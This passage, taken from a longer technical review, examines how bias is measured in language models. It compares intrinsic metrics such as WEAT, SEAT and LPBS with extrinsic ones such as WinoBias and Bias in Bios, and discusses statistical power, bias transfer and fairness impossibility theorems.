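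*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) found that bias measured in a model's representations did not necessarily correlate with bias measured in applications across 19 contextual language models, even after correction for mismatches between the metrics. This result also gives little reason to expect that matching the metrics is enough for one to predict the other.

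### An experiment that could settle the question

The test that needs the least computation would fill in the two missing cells of the table. Researchers would keep the same embeddings and trained coreference systems, and calculate WEAT for each embedding with both the standard lists and the WinoBias words. Katô and Miyao needed about 1,080 hours on nine processors to train their Wikipedia embeddings but only about two hours to measure WEAT, so the extra calculation would add very little computing time.

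The embeddings modified with the WinoBias lists have widely varying gaps, so they would be more informative than those modified with the standard lists. If the standard lists still gave correlations near zero on the WinoBias-modified embeddings, the choice of measuring words would clearly matter. If those correlations were also high, the manipulation would be the better explanation. For the embeddings modified with the standard lists, a low correlation with the WinoBias words could simply mean that the embeddings hardly differ in how they represent occupations.

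A more realistic experiment would use embeddings that nobody had deliberately modified, trained on different texts, with different algorithms and random seeds, because developers have to choose between embeddings like these. Researchers would again score each embedding with both sets of words, and train several coreference systems per embedding to separate real differences from chance. Katô and Miyao did such repeat training only for the unmodified embeddings, with ten runs each.

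Researchers could also split the occupations, calculating WEAT from 20 of them and measuring the coreference gap only on sentences about the other 20. A high correlation would mean that WEAT can predict bias about occupations not on its list. If the correlation disappeared, developers would need to know in advance which occupations will appear in their application.

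## Sentence templates and agreement between metrics in BERT-era models

WEAT needs one vector per word, but BERT's vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. The researcher's choice of sentence can therefore change the bias score.

Researchers tried to solve this with "semantically bleached" templates, which are sentences that mean as little as possible, such as "This is the ___" or "The ___ is here". The vector for "This is the nurse" should reflect "nurse" and almost nothing else. If that were true, the choice of bleached template wouldn't matter.

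### SEAT, CEAT and log-probability scores

SEAT, which Chandler May and colleagues introduced in 2019, has four steps:

1. Insert each seed word into several bleached templates.
2. Run every sentence through the model.
3. Take one vector to represent each sentence.
4. Apply the WEAT formula to these vectors.

Step 3 can use different vectors. SEAT uses the vector of the special marker that BERT places at the start of every input, as programs that classify sentences usually do. Tan and Celis, also in 2019, used the vector that BERT computes for the seed word inside the template.

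The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan published in 2021, replaces the few artificial template sentences with short pieces of real text from Reddit. A seed word has one vector for each piece of text, so CEAT produces a distribution of effect sizes. But its score may depend on how Reddit users write about the seed words.

Log-probability scores do without vectors. BERT learned language by guessing hidden words, so a researcher can hide the pronoun in "___ is a doctor" and look up how likely BERT considers each answer. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, give 62% for "he" and 32% for "she". But BERT often prefers "he" whatever the occupation. The log probability bias score (LPBS), which Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2019, therefore compares each probability p with a baseline π, the probability of the same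 pronoun when the occupation is hidden as well:

LPBS = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

Suppose the baselines for the doctor sentence are 20% for "she" and 60% for "he" (invented figures). The score is log(0.32 / 0.20) − log(0.62 / 0.60) = 0.47 − 0.03 = 0.44, so "doctor" leans female, although BERT assigns "he" almost twice the probability of "she". Without the baselines, the score would be log(0.32 / 0.62) = −0.66.

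The corrected score measures only what the word "doctor" contributes, while the uncorrected one also includes the model's general preference for "he", which could count as a bias too. In a 2020 study of a Dutch language model, Delobelle and other colleagues treated that general preference as the bias and ignored the associations with occupations, because Dutch job names often mark gender.

### Eleven templates on one model

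Delobelle and colleagues tested whether bleached templates are interchangeable. They used eight templates from SEAT, one from Kurita and colleagues and, for comparison, two that clearly carry meaning. The table also shows each template's distance from the first one, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities BERT gives each word for filling the slot in the two templates.

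| Template | Distance, gendered words | Distance, all words |
|---|---|---|
| This is the ___. | 0 | 0 |
| That is the ___. | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| There is the ___. | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Here is the ___. | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| The ___ is here. | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| The ___ is there. | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| The ___ is a person. | 0.17 | 2.35 |
| It is the ___. | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| The ___ is a (hidden word). | 0.83 | 2.57 |
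| The ___ is an engineer. | 1.49 | 4.70 |
| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills. | 0.72 | 5.02 |

For the main experiment, they used only BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and varied the word lists. They drew 20 random subsets, each with ten of 30 stereotypically female professions and ten of 30 stereotypically male ones. Some subsets will contain more strongly stereotyped jobs than others. Two good templates should both give those subsets higher bias scores, so their scores should correlate across the 20 subsets.

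Agreement between templates was poor with the start marker's vector. Correlations for the 55 pairs formed by the eleven templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78. Only 20 were statistically significant, and three of those were negative. "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___" had a correlation of −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased with one tended to look less biased with the other. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their scores were practically unrelated (−0.07).

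The seed word's own vector gave more consistent results: 34 of the 55 correlations were significant, all of them positive, and the highest was 0.97. Delobelle and colleagues also compared six ways of extracting a vector. The four that use the word's own vectors correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.90. The vector of the start marker in a template correlated with these four at only 0.45 to 0.59. That vector summarises the whole sentence, so it also reflects the words of the template.

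A small distance in the table doesn't guarantee similar scores. "There is the ___" is very close to "This is the ___", but when the start marker was used, its scores didn't correlate significantly with those of any template further down the table. The label "bleached" is also unreliable. For gendered words, the supposedly neutral template with a hidden word is further from "This is the ___" than the sentence about a nurse is.

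This experiment compares word lists within one model, but most people who use SEAT want to compare models. Two templates could give different lists of the ten most stereotyped jobs and still both show that one model is much more biased than another. The low correlations are a good reason to use many templates, or the word's own vector, but they don't measure how often changing the template would reverse a ranking of models.

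### Eight metrics on five models

To compare metrics, Delobelle and colleagues scored five models (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and a multilingual BERT) with five intrinsic metrics and three extrinsic ones. The intrinsic metrics were SEAT, two variants of it, LPBS and a score based on CrowS-Pairs, a set of stereotyped sentences. The extrinsic metrics were the gap in true positive rates on Bias in Bios, the WinoBias gap on Type 1 sentences and a variant of WinoBias that measures a general skew towards one gender. They ran every metric with its original templates and seed words because other researchers use it that way.

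SEAT and its two variants agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89. Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics agreed less consistently. The strongest correlation with the Bias in Bios gap was −0.80, and some others were close to zero. Delobelle and colleagues reported no tangible evidence of a link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. They recommended testing models on real tasks and, among intrinsic metrics, preferring those that don't use vectors directly, such as LPBS.

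The negative correlations are puzzling. The paper says they are expected because the Bias in Bios score rises with bias. That explains them only if the intrinsic scores fall with bias, and a SEAT effect size normally rises. If it rose here too, −0.80 would mean that models with more stereotyped vectors treated women and men more equally. With only five models, though, a correlation of this size may be due to chance.

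### How many models a correlation needs

By convention, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when the two metrics are unrelated. For n models, the cutoff is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t comes from standard statistical tables. For five models, t is 3.18 and the cutoff is 3.18 / √(10.1 + 3) = 0.88. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance of finding a significant result if the true correlation is 0.6, which would be high enough to be useful.

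| Number of models | Cutoff for significance | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 19 | 0.46 | 80% |

None of the correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics in the five-model comparison reached 0.88 in absolute value, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with five models. But a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.6 about four times out of five, so the lack of significant results is very weak evidence that there is no link. The observed correlation of −0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.99 to 0.28.

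These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but they are often related. DistilBERT, for instance, is a compressed version of BERT. Five related models provide less information than five independent ones would.

### Nineteen models and attempts to align the metrics

The largest study of this kind from the BERT era is *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, by Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues. They scored 19 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and GPT families for gender, racial and religious bias. Two of their intrinsic metrics, CEAT and a log-probability score, measure how strongly a group is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words.

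Two extrinsic metrics measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless text that mentions a group. One classifier detects toxic comments and the other detects hate speech. The other extrinsic metrics use BOLD, a collection of sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. The language model completes each sentence, and other classifiers rate the result for toxicity, sentiment, stereotypes or "regard" (how respectfully it describes the group).

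To get one number per model, Cao and colleagues took the variance of the scores across groups. If a metric gives four racial groups the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9) / 4 = 3.5. The variance doesn't depend on which group gets which score, so two metrics could correlate perfectly even if a model scored as most hostile to Black people on one and to white people on the other.

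| Extrinsic metric (number of models) | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log-prob. | Race, CEAT | Race, log-prob. | Religion, CEAT | Religion, log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (19) | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech detection (19) | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of generated text (12) | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
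| Sentiment of generated text (12) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

More than half of these 24 correlations are negative. By the cutoffs above, only 0.73 and 0.67 are significantly positive, and −0.58 is barely significantly negative. Chance would produce about one significant result in 24. According to a footnote, the last two rows exclude seven of the 19 models mentioned in the title because they are unsuitable for generating text, so those correlations are less certain than a sample of 19 would suggest.

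Cao and colleagues then looked for reasons. CEAT and the log-probability score used pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the extrinsic metrics concerned toxicity, so the researchers recalculated CEAT with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "garbage", and 20 words typical of harmless comments, such as "thank" and "friend". They also tried using the same racial groups in both metrics, taking the prompts from the same dataset, and removing prompts that were themselves toxic or stereotyped.

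| Repair | Metrics compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic words in CEAT | CEAT and toxicity of generated text, gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Toxic words in CEAT | CEAT and hate speech detection, race | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Toxic words in CEAT | CEAT and toxicity detection, gender | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Same groups | StereoSet and regard, race | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Same groups | StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text, race | −0.18 | 0.08 |
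| Same source of sentences | StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text, race | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Biased prompts removed | CEAT and sentiment of generated text, religion | −0.42 | 0.11 |

Changing the words helped most, raising the average of all nine correlations between CEAT and a toxicity or hate speech metric from 0.11 to 0.39. Katô and Miyao had found a much larger improvement for WEAT, but they had also modified their embeddings using the words they measured. Cao and colleagues didn't modify their models, so their result is clearer evidence that matching the words helps.

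The matching explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, however. Correlations rose the least for toxicity detection, by about 0.15 on average, even though the toxic words came from that task's dataset and should have helped it most. Katô and Miyao's results were similarly disappointing when they took WEAT's words from hateful tweets.

The other repairs moved the correlations from slightly negative to slightly positive. With 12 models, that change could easily be noise. The paper says that removing biased prompts raised the correlation between StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text to 0.10 for religion, but its table already gives 0.10 without that step.

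### A setting unrelated to bias

Extrinsic scores for generated text also depend on generation settings such as temperature, which controls how often a language model chooses less likely words. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-2 five sentence beginnings, such as "Islam teaches that the creation of", and generated 100 completions of each at two temperatures. A classifier rated 4.6% of the completions negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at 1.0.

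With 500 completions at each temperature, a difference this large is clearly not due to chance. If a paper reported negative sentiment towards Muslims without giving the temperature, its result couldn't be compared with another paper's. But all five prompts were about Islam, so the test can't show whether the gap between religions also changes with temperature. If a higher temperature made completions about every religion more negative by the same amount, a score based on differences between groups would stay the same.

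Deleting a fifth of the words in 500 completions had a smaller effect, lowering the share rated negative from 13.6% to 12.2%.

### Text with a known amount of bias

All these comparisons lack a known correct answer, so if SEAT and WinoBias disagree about BERT, nobody knows which is right. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* by setting the level of bias in the text themselves.

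The researchers wrote templates such as "the ___ enjoyed his/her lunch" and filled them with 100 occupations. For each occupation, they chose at random how often it would appear with each gender, ethnicity and religion. They made 16 such collections of text, each with 29,800 training examples, and continued training BERT on them, five times per collection. Unlike a model pretrained from scratch, BERT had already learned its usual associations. Because the random proportions were unrelated to real stereotypes, they make it possible to separate what the model learned in the experiment from what it had learned before.

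They then scored the retrained models with several intrinsic metrics on the same test sentences. As a baseline, they hid the gender, ethnicity or religion in each sentence and measured the probabilities BERT gave to the possible answers. The table gives the correlation between each score and the bias in the training text.

| Metric | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-word probabilities (baseline) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
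| SEAT | 0.64 | – | – |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| RIPA | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Direct bias | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Classifier test | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Clustering test | 0.16 | – | – |

For gender, SEAT did as well as the baseline. Schröder and colleagues argue that earlier studies found so little agreement partly because each metric used its own words and templates, and that a shared set of test sentences makes the metrics more compatible. The results for SEAT and the neighbour test support this argument, but direct bias and RIPA agree only moderately with the baseline even for gender. Most metrics captured little of the bias across five ethnic groups and four religious groups, possibly because a model can represent two genders along a single direction but needs something more complicated for several religions.

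SEAT and the neighbour test also had an advantage. Both require the tester to specify which occupations are stereotyped and in which direction. Schröder and colleagues took this information from the true proportions in the training text, with some random error added, but someone testing an ordinary model has to guess.

SEAT was also the least stable metric in the gender test. When Schröder and colleagues retrained BERT on the same text, SEAT scores for individual occupations often changed sign, partly because they were already close to zero. Du and colleagues had found that retraining hardly affected scores in static embeddings, so this instability may be an additional problem with contextual models. Schröder and colleagues' experiment didn't include an application, so it can't show whether SEAT predicts unequal treatment.

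### Bias from pretraining and bias from task data

Developers usually adapt a model such as BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. An application can therefore pick up a stereotype during either pretraining or fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two sources in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes from pretraining cause harm after fine-tuning.

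They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they measured bias with a log-probability score for occupations and with the sentiment of the words RoBERTa suggests after terms like "gay" or "Muslim". Afterwards, they measured true positive rates for each occupation and false positive rates for each identity term.

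Occupations that leaned female in RoBERTa tended to have relatively higher true positive rates for women in the finished classifier (r = 0.43), and the correlation for identity terms was 0.59. These correlations suggest that bias carries over from pretraining, but the bias before and after fine-tuning could also have a common cause, since the pretraining text and the biographies both come from a world where most surgeons are men.

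Steed and colleagues checked this with a regression that also included the share of women's biographies in each occupation. The log-probability score alone explained 3% of the variation in the gender gap. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%, and the effect of the log-probability score changed from positive to negative. For biographies, the task data therefore seem to account for the original correlation. The regression has 140 data points, but they come from 28 occupations with five templates each, so its results are less certain than they would be with 140 independent points.

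The toxicity results differ, although the paper draws the same conclusion from both tasks. Adding the share of toxic comments for each identity term raised the explained variation from 7% to 29%, but the coefficient for bias before fine-tuning hardly changed (0.569 and 0.568). The task data matter a good deal here, but they don't account for the link with pretraining.

In experiments with biographies, Steed and colleagues projected the gender direction out of the vectors at up to 50 times the normal strength, and the pattern of gaps across occupations stayed almost the same (r = 0.96 with the original pattern). The correlation was 0.93 without any pretraining, and 0.94 when women and men had equal numbers of biographies in each occupation. The share of women in an occupation therefore predicts the gaps well, but changing it does little to remove them.

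For toxicity, they combined the two kinds of change. The figures below are correlations with the false positive pattern of the ordinary model.

| | All task data | Identity terms removed from task data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

A pretrained model can call a comment toxic because it contains the word "gay", even if that word never appears in the task data. A model without pretraining can learn the same association from the task data alone. The pattern disappears only when both sources are removed. This would explain why many experiments find that debiasing a model before fine-tuning has little effect, and why that result is poor evidence that pretraining is harmless.

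Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with early debiasing. They first trained a model on one or more tasks with an added penalty for bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without further debiasing. They report that this reduced bias in the later task, in tests covering hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because they subtracted a direction from the vectors, whereas Jin, Barbieri and colleagues changed the model by training it on a task.

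### Bias transfer in newer language models

Many people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias carries over when it is adapted this way. They turned WinoBias into multiple-choice questions and used Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models.

Their main change was to use the same metric for the intrinsic and extrinsic scores. For each of the 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chooses it when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. For the intrinsic score, they took the model's answer from its word probabilities. For the extrinsic score, they prompted the model for an answer, with or without worked examples. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. For other kinds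 of bias, measured on BBQ, the minimum correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

These correlations are much higher than those from the BERT era, but they measure something else. Cao and colleagues asked whether models with more intrinsic bias also have more extrinsic bias. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether the same occupations lean the same way within one model. If prompting halved the bias of every occupation, their correlation would be exactly 1. Their averages show what happened to the size of the bias and the ranking of the models:

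| Model | Average bias, word probabilities | Average bias, prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 25.72% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06% | 29.15% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 27.07% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 11.18% |

The largest model is the least biased in both columns. The smaller Llama model is the most biased by word probabilities but the third most biased when prompted. Four models are far too few to estimate a correlation between the columns, but they do show that the pattern of stereotypes can be similar under both measures even when the models rank differently.

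The unchanged weights and shared test sentences also make a high correlation less surprising. Comparing training stages is more informative because the weights change. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the intrinsic scores of Mistral and Falcon before and after training to follow instructions, and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The average bias fell from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon. For these two models, most of the gender bias measured by WinoBias was already present after pretraining.

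Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the model Olmo 3 through more stages, because its developers publish a version from each one. They gave it 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", rather than questions about social groups, and counted it as biased if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They call a bias deep if the model usually gives the same answer when the request is set in an everyday situation, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it doesn't.

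| Stage of training | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Later training added many shallow biases and few deep ones. The deeper a bias in the fine-tuned model, the more often the model's top answer matched the pretrained model's, from 21% of the time for the shallowest biases to 62% for the deepest. Some of the mismatches could come from formatting, since Vo and colleagues had to present the questions differently to the pretrained model, which had not learned to follow instructions.

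If social stereotypes behave the same way, a test with a single wording would mix associations from pretraining with habits from later training that disappear when the question changes. But a stereotype about nurses is very different from a preference for the monarch butterfly, and developers train models specifically to avoid such stereotypes.

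## One occupation classifier scored with different metrics and test sets

An extrinsic metric is calculated from a system's actual mistakes, so it might depend less on the researcher's choices than WEAT or SEAT does. Orgad and Belinkov tested this by scoring the predictions of a RoBERTa classifier, trained on the Bias in Bios dataset of online biographies, in nine ways on three versions of the test set.

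The original test set has roughly the same mix of people as the training data, in which 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons are women. The other two versions have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. Orgad and Belinkov made one by deleting biographies of the more common gender (subsampling) and the other by repeating biographies of the less common one (oversampling).

Six of the nine scores use the gaps between women and men in true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and precision. For each rate, Orgad and Belinkov either added up the sizes of the 28 occupation gaps or, like De-Arteaga and colleagues, correlated the gaps (women minus men) with the share of women in each occupation. The other three scores come from general fairness criteria:

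- Independence: the predictions have the same distribution for women and men.
- Separation: among people who really have the same occupation, the predictions have the same distribution for women and men. This covers gaps in TPR and FPR.
- Sufficiency: among people for whom the classifier predicts the same occupation, the real occupations have the same distribution for women and men. This covers gaps in precision.

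For each criterion, the score is the sum of the distances between each gender's distribution and the overall distribution. A score of 0 means the criterion holds exactly.

| Score | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gaps, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR gaps, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
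| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Balancing the test set barely changes the TPR and FPR results, but it changes the precision correlation from strongly positive to strongly negative. In occupations where most workers are women, the classifier is relatively more precise for women on the original test set and relatively less precise for them on the balanced ones. Sufficiency improves with oversampling and gets much worse with subsampling.

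### Why the precision gap changes sign

Precision is the share of the people labelled "nurse" who really are nurses, so it depends on how many nurses there are to find. For one group,

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where p is the base rate, the share of the group who work in that occupation. The top line is the share of the group that the classifier correctly labels "nurse". The bottom line adds those it labels "nurse" by mistake.

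Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of nurses of either gender, but wrongly labels as nurses 2% of women and 1% of men in other occupations. The table applies these rates to 10,000 women and 10,000 men, first assuming that 10% of the women and 1% of the men are nurses, then that 5% of each group are.

| | Women, original | Men, original | Women, balanced | Men, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
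| Nurses | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Nurses labelled "nurse" | 800 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Others labelled "nurse" | 180 | 99 | 190 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The precision gap goes from +0.37 to −0.13, although the classifier makes mistakes at exactly the same rates. Rewriting the formula as odds makes the reason easier to see:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

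With the original base rates, p / (1 − p) is 11 times as high for women as for men, while TPR / FPR is half as high, so the base rates have the larger effect. Balancing makes p / (1 − p) equal, and only the difference in false positives remains.

The base rates in this example are plausible. In a random sample of the test data used in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), 46.1% of the biographies are about women. If 91% of nurses are women, nursing is about 12 times as common among the women in the dataset as among the men. The pattern is reversed for surgeons, so across many occupations the correlation is positive on the original test set and negative on the balanced ones. Orgad and Belinkov similarly explain that a classifier trained on data in which most nurses are women assigns women to nursing too often, and that this mistake shows up on the balanced data.

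They also interpret a strong correlation, positive or negative, as evidence of learned bias. That seems right for the balanced test sets but not for the original one. Suppose removing the stereotype gave the classifier equal error rates for both genders, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Its precision gap on the original data would then widen from +0.37 to +0.51.

One published figure doesn't fit the explanation. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) tested the same kind of classifier on a subsampled test set and reported a precision correlation of +0.40, compared with −0.89 in the later paper. The scores that don't involve precision are very similar in the two papers. But the sum of the precision gaps is 0.015 in the earlier paper and 3.69 in the later one, so the correlations most likely differ because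 precision was calculated differently.

### How balancing affects the other scores

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that TPR and FPR stay the same when only a group's base rate changes, while precision and the share of people who receive a given label can change. For instance, the share of women who are nurses might rise while a typical female nurse has the same kind of biography as before.

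Balancing the test set doesn't change TPR, except by chance, because deleting female nurses at random leaves the classifier recognising about the same proportion of them. It can change FPR, because "not a nurse" covers 27 other occupations and balancing changes their mix. If the classifier often mistakes dietitians for nurses, the FPR for nursing depends on the share of dietitians among the non-nurses. In practice, the FPR scores hardly changed.

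Independence has to improve when the test set is balanced. In the example, the classifier labels 9.8% of women and 1.8% of men as nurses on the original test set, and 5.9% and 5.0% on the balanced one. Even a perfect classifier would violate independence on the original test set, because a larger share of the women in it are nurses.

The two balanced test sets also differ from each other. For every 100 nurses in the original data, subsampling leaves about 18, and oversampling produces about 182. If nurses make up 10% of each gender, the classifier in the example has a precision gap of −0.08, but if they make up 1%, the gap is −0.16. This could explain why the precision gaps add up to more after subsampling than after oversampling. It may also explain part of the twelvefold difference in sufficiency, but hardly all of it.

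The most surprising result is that the separation score falls from 2.27 to 0.23 with oversampling. Separation concerns only people with the same occupation, so its score should be about as stable as TPR. One reason for the fall is that the score compares each gender with everyone in the occupation. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses. If 90% of nurses are women, the overall rate is 88%, which is 2 points from the women's rate and 18 from the men's. In a balanced test set, the overall rate is 80%, which is 10 points from both. The distances, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, add up to 0.117 in the first case and 0.065 in the second, even though the classifier's behaviour has not changed. This is a fall of only about half, so most of the tenfold drop must have another cause.

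### Balanced or realistic test data

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets, arguing that data for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. Balanced sets are good for testing whether a classifier has learned to treat women's and men's biographies differently.

A recruiter who uses the classifier to search for nurses needs to know how many of the people it finds are really nurses. With the invented figures, 55% of the men it labels "nurse" would be in other occupations if the recruiter's candidates resembled the original data. On the balanced test set, the figure would be only 19%. For this purpose, the test data should have the same base rates as the candidates. The original test set may not match them either, since people with online biographies aren't a random sample of job applicants. If a paper gives TPR and FPR for each group, a reader can put other base rates into the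 formula to get a rough estimate.

Rare occupations make bias scores less reliable with any test set. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) calculated six fairness measures for all 553 million possible outcomes of a test with 56 people. They found that gaps in TPR and precision were more sensitive to class imbalance than gaps in accuracy. This doesn't contradict Asiaee and Aryan's proof, which concerns the true rates rather than estimates from a few people. If each group contains a single nurse, for example, each TPR can only be 0 or 1, so the gap must be −1, 0 or 1.

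Recent papers that use Bias in Bios make these choices in different ways:

- *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) keeps an occupation only if the test set has at least 200 biographies of each gender.
- *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) combines the training and test data and compares how well a model can tell professors from everyone else among women and among men.
- *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses TPR gaps, but the model only has to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician.
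- *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* scores 16 language models by how much the distribution of predicted occupations differs between women and men, which is a test of independence.

A low score on that last test can be misleading. Professors make up 30.0% of the sample, so a program that always answered "professor" would be right that often and have a gap of zero. One of the 16 models, SmolLM2-1.7B, was right 28.7% of the time and had a gap of 13.3%.

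### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

The classifier with equal error rates but unequal precision is an example of a general result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved it while studying COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. Her equation is a rearrangement of the precision formula:

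FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision and TPR would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. In the case of nurses, with base rates of 10% for women and 1% for men, a classifier with precision and TPR of 0.8 for both groups would mislabel 2.2% of the women who are not nurses, but only 0.2% of the men who are not.

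Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They required that a score of 70%, for example, mean a 70% chance in both groups. They also required that the average score be the same in both groups among people who turn out positive, and among those who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even for the conditions to hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

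A classifier can meet all the criteria on a balanced test set because base rates are equal there, so equal error rates also mean equal precision. But the criteria conflict again when someone uses the same classifier on people with unequal base rates. A paper that reports separation and one that reports sufficiency can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either being wrong.

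*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in every context, because fairness requirements differ across uses and populations. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify fairness, since two groups can still differ in some way the checklist doesn't cover. Adding metrics can reveal more kinds of unfairness, but it can't show that none remains.

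### How many metrics researchers use

Few papers on gender bias come close to measuring everything they could. In Orgad and Belinkov's survey, a third of the papers report only intrinsic scores, 22 use one to three extrinsic metrics, and only two use more. Most give no reason for their choice of metrics. A paper that measured only TPR gaps would have completely missed the effect of balancing.

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers and found 26 extrinsic metrics that met their criteria. Of these, 22 fit a common scheme that combines a score for a set of examples, such as the false positive rate, with a way of comparing scores. Some compare pairs of groups, some compare each group with a background such as the whole test set, and some calculate one number, such as a standard deviation, from all the groups at once.

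Czarnowska and colleagues then tested many of these metrics on three RoBERTa models, two for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and one for finding names. On one of the sentiment models, a metric based on false negatives showed a clear bias against sentences that mention cisgender people, while the corresponding metric for false positives showed none. They conclude that the model treats this group differently only in positive sentences. However, they also mention that false positives were unlikely in their simple template sentences, which may be why the second metric showed no bias.

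A bias score also depends on how the metric combines results. Two influential metrics from Dixon and colleagues add up the differences for all groups without dividing by the number of groups, so scores tend to be higher in studies with more groups. Orgad and Belinkov's scores likewise tend to rise with the number of occupations, because they are sums over occupations. Their TPR score of 2.35 is an average gap of 0.084 across 28 occupations, and the same average across ten occupations would give a score of 0.84.

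The same gap can also look small as a difference and large as a ratio. In the nurse example, the false positive rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, or by a factor of two. Czarnowska and colleagues prefer differences because ratios exaggerate gaps between very low rates. But the factor of two determines precision in a balanced test set, so a difference can hide important information.

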